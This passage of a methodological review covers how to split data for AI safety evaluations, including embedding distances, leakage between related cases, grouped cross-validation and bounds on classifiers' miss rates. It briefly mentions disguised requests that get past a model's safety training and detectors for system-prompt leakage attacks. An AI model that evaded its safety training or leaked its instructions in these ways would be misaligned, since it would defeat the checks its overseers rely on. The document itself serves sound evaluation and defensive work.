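Rescaling can't restore a difference that the embedding has lost. Some researchers train networks under a constraint that keeps different inputs apart, but a team using a finished model can't add one. The team can instead compare requests by a second measure, such as the words they share, and have a person read the pairs that are close by one measure and far apart by the other.

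### The model, the layer and the pooling method

Two teams can use the same language model and still get different distances. A model with 32 layers offers 32 sets of activations, and each can be pooled in several ways. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that embeddings became more uneven from layer to layer in some versions of Llama. Distances can also depend on the instructions given to an embedding model. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated about 13 dimensions for E5-Mistral with instructions to prepare texts for clustering and about 51 with instructions to treat them as search queries.

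In safety evaluations, the choice of layer can also affect how much distances reflect a request's harmfulness and how much they reflect the model's tendency to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) compared two directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one associated with harmful requests and one with refusals. They were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. Distances from a late layer may therefore partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and a disguised request that gets past the model's safety training could lie far from a refused request for the same thing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a similar difference between token positions when it compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the fixed text that follows it. The groupings by harmfulness and by refusal didn't always match.

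The split can also be circular when the model under evaluation supplies the distances. Suppose a team built a classifier like Khatri and colleagues' detector, which reads a language model's internal activations, and used the same activations to split its requests. If the language model represents a new attack almost exactly like a harmless request, the classifier will probably miss it. Kennard-Stone will not give that attack any priority either, because it uses the same activations, so the split will have the same blind spot as the classifier it is supposed to test.

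An embedding from a separately trained model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because many models train on much the same text and can share blind spots.

### A distance-aware judge

The closest test in AI evaluation used distances to choose examples for a judge, not to split data. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model which of two answers to an instruction was better. The method embeds the instruction as 384 numbers, finds the five most similar instructions in a labelled pool, and shows them to the judge with the answers that people preferred. The paper compares this method with several fixed sets of examples, including one chosen by greedy farthest-first selection. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on 50 cases.

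| Examples shown to the judge | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to each case | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Farthest-first selection | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Nearest to the pool's average | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| None | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| None, but with a scoring rubric | 74.7% | 64.0% |

The nearest examples gave the best results with both judges, but their lead over farthest-first selection with GPT-5.1 was only four percentage points and not statistically significant.

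A more serious problem is that the human label was 0 in every case, so a judge that always answered 0 would score 100%, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The nearest examples may have improved the judge's reasoning or just made it answer 0 more often, and accuracy on these cases can't distinguish the two. The fixed examples came from the same pool and had the same label, so copying the examples' label doesn't fully explain the difference between the methods. A test with equal numbers of both labels would show whether the judge reasoned better or just answered 0 more often.

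The study also looked for instructions with similar wording but different logic. The researchers turned each instruction into a graph of its causal, contrasting and conditional links, then counted the edits needed to turn one graph into another. They combined this count with the embedding distance and identified 91 of 480 cases (19%) where the embedding alone had picked examples with a different logical structure. This matters for safety evaluations because "explain how to do this" and "explain how to prevent this" can share nearly all their words. But the 19% depends on the graph method being right, and the researchers didn't report having people check the 91 cases.

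### Testing a distance before using it

A team can find out whether a distance has anything to do with risk by checking whether near neighbours have similar risk labels. If H is the set of high-risk cases, the test computes

neighbour agreement = (1 / (k |H|)) Σ over i in H of (number of high-risk cases among the k nearest neighbours of i)

With ten high-risk requests and k = 5, there are 50 neighbours to check. If the distance is unrelated to risk, each one is high-risk with probability 9/999, so on average fewer than one of the 50 would be high-risk. Finding 15 would be strong evidence that the distance reflects risk. In the six-case example, C's nearest neighbour is B and E's is D. Both neighbours are harmless, so the agreement for k = 1 is zero.

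The team should remove near-copies first, because almost any distance would pass the test if the data held ten versions of one attack. It should also leave the target out of the distance. SPXY's joint distance puts cases with similar risk scores close together by design, so it would pass even if the inputs were random. Repeating the calculation with language, length or source in place of risk shows what else the distance groups by. If nearly all neighbours share a language and almost none share a risk label, the split will mostly spread cases by language.

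Ten high-risk cases allow only a rough test of this kind, but a team can write more test cases. Each consists of a dangerous request, a reworded version of it, and a harmless request that looks similar. The earlier requests for a phishing email and a staff warning about phishing could be the dangerous and harmless requests in one triplet. A topic-based embedding is likely to get such cases wrong. The distance gets a triplet right if the reworded request is closer to the original than the harmless one is. With 40 triplets, a distance that had a 50% chance of getting each one right would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time.

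It also helps to repeat the split with a different embedding model. Two validation sets of 200 requests chosen independently at random from a pool of 1,000 would share 40 on average, so an overlap of 45 would mean that the split depends almost entirely on the choice of embedding. The team should compare the high-risk requests in the validation sets separately, since the two sets could share 150 requests but none of the high-risk ones. It can then train the classifier on each split and see how much the missed-attack rate changes, although with two high-risk requests in each validation set, chance alone could move the rate from 0% to 100%.

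A split can be poor even if it looks good under a second embedding. Two embeddings that both group requests by topic will give similar results, and both may fail the triplet test.

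## Building and checking a split for an AI safety evaluation

A team with a distance that passes these tests still has to decide which cases belong together, how many high-risk cases to hold back and how to report the results.

### How recent evaluations divide their cases

Many AI evaluations still split their cases at random. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predicted how many answers a language model would give to a prompt before one was unsafe. They first tested their method on 100,000 simulated prompts, randomly split into 45% for training, 45% for calibration and 10% for testing. They also randomly split 99,442 real prompts into 50% for training, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. Random splitting suits their method, a form of conformal prediction. As usual with such methods,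 its guarantee can fail for a subgroup, such as the prompts with the riskiest predictions.

A random split can leave few cases of the rarer class even when the pool is fairly large. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied AI judges that decide whether a model's reasoning leads to the right answer on exam questions. He used a random third of the questions to measure how often each judge was wrong, and the rest as a test set. In biology, that third had about 239 questions, and the model Gemma 3 got only about 50 of them wrong. One judge recognized 35% of these wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 49%. For right answers, the interval was less than half as wide, from 68% to 81%.

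Some evaluations control the split more closely. *YouthSafe* (2025), a benchmark of risks to young people who talk to chatbots, keeps its six risk categories in the same proportions on both sides of an 80/20 split. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) splits the prompts from each of its benchmarks 60/40 and acknowledges that the results don't measure performance on prompts from other sources.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits its detector on 80% of the safe cases and keeps all of the roughly 314,000 unsafe cases for evaluation. This is possible because the detector learns only from safe cases. A team can use this split only if its classifier can also be trained without high-risk examples.

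A brief literature search found no published AI safety evaluation that uses Kennard-Stone or SPXY to split its cases, though one may exist.

### Keeping related cases together

Safety datasets often contain many versions of the same case. When versions of one case end up in both the training and validation sets, the validation score can be too high. This problem is called leakage.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize harmful answers from language models. They put each question to 16 models, using several attack techniques and settings, and their 5,406 main questions produced about 99 answers each. A random 80/20 split of the answers would put almost every question on both sides. A classifier could then learn which questions tend to get harmful answers instead of what makes an answer harmful. To prevent this, they used five-fold cross-validation,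 kept all answers to a question in the same fold, and balanced the share of harmful answers across folds.

The design of the evaluation can also create related cases. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested panels of AI judges, partly on pairs of answers. They included each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and always kept both copies in the same set.

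When related cases have no shared label, a team has to find them from the text. *Gate AI* (2026) compares the five-character sequences in each pair of texts and groups texts that have at least 80% of their distinct sequences in common. It then runs cross-validation twice, once with texts assigned to parts at random and once with each group kept within one part, and measures leakage by the difference between the scores. If the search finds no groups, both runs use random parts, so comparing them gives no information about leakage. The search would also miss a paraphrase with entirely different wording, so a team should also use what it knows about where its cases came from.

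Leakage can change which model looks best as well as how good it looks. *Refnd* (2026) predicted how well peptides (short chains of amino acids) kill microbes. With random splits, a neural network's predictions correlated at 0.664 with the measured values, compared with 0.599 for a linear model. When the split kept similar peptides on the same side, both correlations fell to about 0.51, and the linear model was slightly ahead.

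*When Benchmarks Lie* compared random splits with held-out datasets on each of four language models. The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher with random splits. A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Reweighting the training prompts and several other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

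Holding back whole groups doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held back each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. The paper grouped only the attacks by family, so the result is weaker evidence that the detector would avoid false alarms on unfamiliar harmless prompts.

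A case can also belong to two groups. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), each attack case combines confidential content with an attack template. The paper uses one held-out set with new content, another with new templates, and a third where both are new. A team can then see whether a detector struggles with unfamiliar content, unfamiliar attacks or only the combination.

### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below combines steps that researchers have used separately, mostly outside AI safety. No one has directly tested the whole sequence.

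1. Write down the purpose of the evaluation and the risk score above which a case counts as high-risk.
2. Group paraphrases, answers to the same prompt and cases from the same scenario.
3. Draw whole groups at random for a test set, stratified by risk, and leave it untouched until the end.
4. Divide the remaining groups between training and validation within risk bands, either at random or by a distance method.
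5. Check the split before training anything.
6. Report the results for each risk band, followed by an overall result reweighted to natural proportions.

Which cases count as related depends on how the classifier will be used. If it will face new scenarios, the team should keep all cases from each scenario on the same side of the split. If it will face only the same scenarios, splitting the cases within each scenario is a fairer test, though the team should still keep near-copies together.

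The team should first fix the risk score above which a case counts as high-risk, because moving this threshold later can hide failures. If a classifier misses a case with a score of 0.52, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 turns the miss into a correct result, because the case no longer counts as high-risk. The team should also justify its severity levels. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their levels.

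Teams also have to decide how to handle disputed labels. Jeon and colleagues used seven AI judges, whose agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one version of their training data, they dropped the answers that between one and four judges called harmful, which removed 45% of the data. Dropping disputed answers can give a classifier cleaner training examples, but doing the same in validation would probably make the test too easy.

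**Allocating groups.** A group of cases from one scenario can include both high-risk and ordinary cases, so it can't always be assigned to a single risk band. The team can instead sort the groups by how many high-risk cases they contain, then draw groups from each category.

Random allocation is the safer default because the team knows each group's chance of selection. A distance method is worth considering if the distance passes the neighbour and triplet tests and there are too few groups to rely on chance. The team could represent each group by the average embedding of its high-risk cases, then use a method that matches the two sets' distributions or assigns groups to each set alternately. Kennard-Stone and SPXY are less suitable because they put every group they select into the training set. The test set remains a random sample whichever method the team uses for this split.

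To check the split, the team should count the high-risk cases and the groups they come from in each set, and measure how far each high-risk case is from the nearest one in validation. It should also search for near-copies between the two sets and read the closest pairs. If a check fails, the team can correct the groups or the stratification and draw the split again. It shouldn't look at any classifier's score when deciding whether to redraw.

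**Reporting.** The result for each risk band should include the number of cases and the number of groups. For the overall result, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests are also more common, so unrefused ones would be about six times as frequent as unrefused self-harm requests.

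### An example with 2,000 transcripts

Suppose a team has 2,000 transcripts of an AI agent and wants a classifier that flags dangerous behaviour. The transcripts come from 25 scenarios, with 80 transcripts each. Forty transcripts are high-risk: five scenarios have four each, and the other 20 have one each. The classifier must work in new scenarios, so the team puts all the transcripts from a scenario on the same side of the split.

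The team first draws a test set of five scenarios, one with four high-risk transcripts and four with one each. Eight of the set's 400 transcripts are therefore high-risk, the same 2% as in the whole pool. The remaining 20 scenarios contain 32 high-risk transcripts, and the table compares three ways to divide them between training and validation. The last two rows give the 95% upper bound on the miss rate if the classifier misses no high-risk transcripts in validation, using the formula for independent cases.

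| | 8 in validation | 20 from few scenarios | 20 from many scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in validation | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| High-risk transcripts left for training | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Scenarios left for training | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| All transcripts left for training | 1,200 | 960 | 480 |
| Upper bound, counting transcripts | 31% | 14% | 14% |
| Upper bound, counting scenarios | 45% | 31% | 19% |

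Increasing the number of high-risk transcripts in validation from eight to 20 halves the number available for training. The upper bound falls from 31% to 14% if the transcripts are independent, but transcripts from the same scenario often aren't.

In the extreme case, the classifier catches either all of a scenario's high-risk transcripts or none of them. Twenty transcripts from eight scenarios are then only eight separate tests, and the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the classifier fails is 31%. The truth is probably between this extreme and full independence. If each scenario had a 50% chance of being all-or-nothing and its transcripts were otherwise independent, the upper bound would be about 21%.

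Putting the 20 transcripts from 14 scenarios into validation gives stronger evidence but leaves only six scenarios for training the classifier. The team can measure how much this matters by training one version on 24 high-risk transcripts and another on 12 of those 24, then comparing them on the same validation set. If the classifier needs no further fitting, all 32 high-risk transcripts can go into validation.

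The same caution applies to much larger evaluations. Jeon and colleagues tested their final classifiers on 42,899 answers, but these came from only 1,400 prompts in two other benchmarks. An interval that treated every answer as independent would probably be too narrow.

### Grouped cross-validation and repeated splits

If training takes little compute, grouped cross-validation makes better use of the 32 high-risk transcripts than any of the three splits in the table. The team divides the 20 scenarios into four parts, each containing one scenario with four high-risk transcripts and four scenarios with one each.

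In each round, the team trains on 24 high-risk transcripts, the same number as in the first column of the table. After four rounds, it has checked all 32 high-risk transcripts instead of eight. If it finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 9% counting transcripts and 14% counting scenarios. The team can then train a final classifier on all 32 and measure it once on the test set.

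Repeated stratified splits are more useful when the team wants to know how much the result depends on the split. Zhu and colleagues averaged over 30 grouped splits. Repeated splits also let the team choose the validation set's size separately from the number of rounds, whereas four-fold cross-validation always holds back a quarter of the data in each round.

The team needs to repeat the split enough times to check every scenario. If each split holds back a random quarter of the scenarios, a given scenario has a 24% chance of never being in validation after five splits. After 30 splits, the chance is about 0.02%. But the 30 splits all use the same 20 scenarios, so they don't provide 30 times as much evidence. The spread of their results shows how sensitive the score is to the split, and it can be much smaller than the uncertainty about new scenarios.

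### Trying many splits or many classifiers

Repeated splits are misleading if the team reports only the best one. Suppose an existing classifier misses six of the 32 high-risk transcripts, or 19%. If the team draws eight of the 32 at random for validation, ignoring scenarios for simplicity, there is a 15% chance that none of the eight is a miss. If it draws ten such sets, there is an 80% chance that at least one contains no misses, and reporting only that set would hide the 19% miss rate.

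To prevent this, the team can write down the splitting rule, the number of splits and the random seed before seeing any scores, then report every result. Fiedler similarly warns against choosing whichever statistical correction for a judge's errors gives the most favourable estimate.

Testing many classifiers on one validation set creates a related problem. Zhu and colleagues use a standard result for choosing the best of m candidates on n validation cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's true error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

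2 √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With ten classifiers, 20 independent high-risk transcripts and δ = 5%, the bound is 77 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing about the choice of classifier.

Jawad and colleagues use a correction that is more informative when a classifier makes few mistakes. They divide the allowed chance of error equally among the candidates and calculate a separate upper bound for each. If one of ten classifiers misses none of 20 independent high-risk transcripts, the upper bound on its miss rate is 23% instead of 14%. The correction works only if the team fixes the ten candidates before looking at the validation results.

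If the team uses those results to design the next classifier, it needs a stricter method. Jawad and colleagues limit how much information from the held-out attacks reaches the search. Their program first calculates an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If the held-out attacks support that bound, the program reports only the training figure. Otherwise, it reports a rounded estimate from the held-out attacks and counts this as a failure. After too many failures, the search has to stop.
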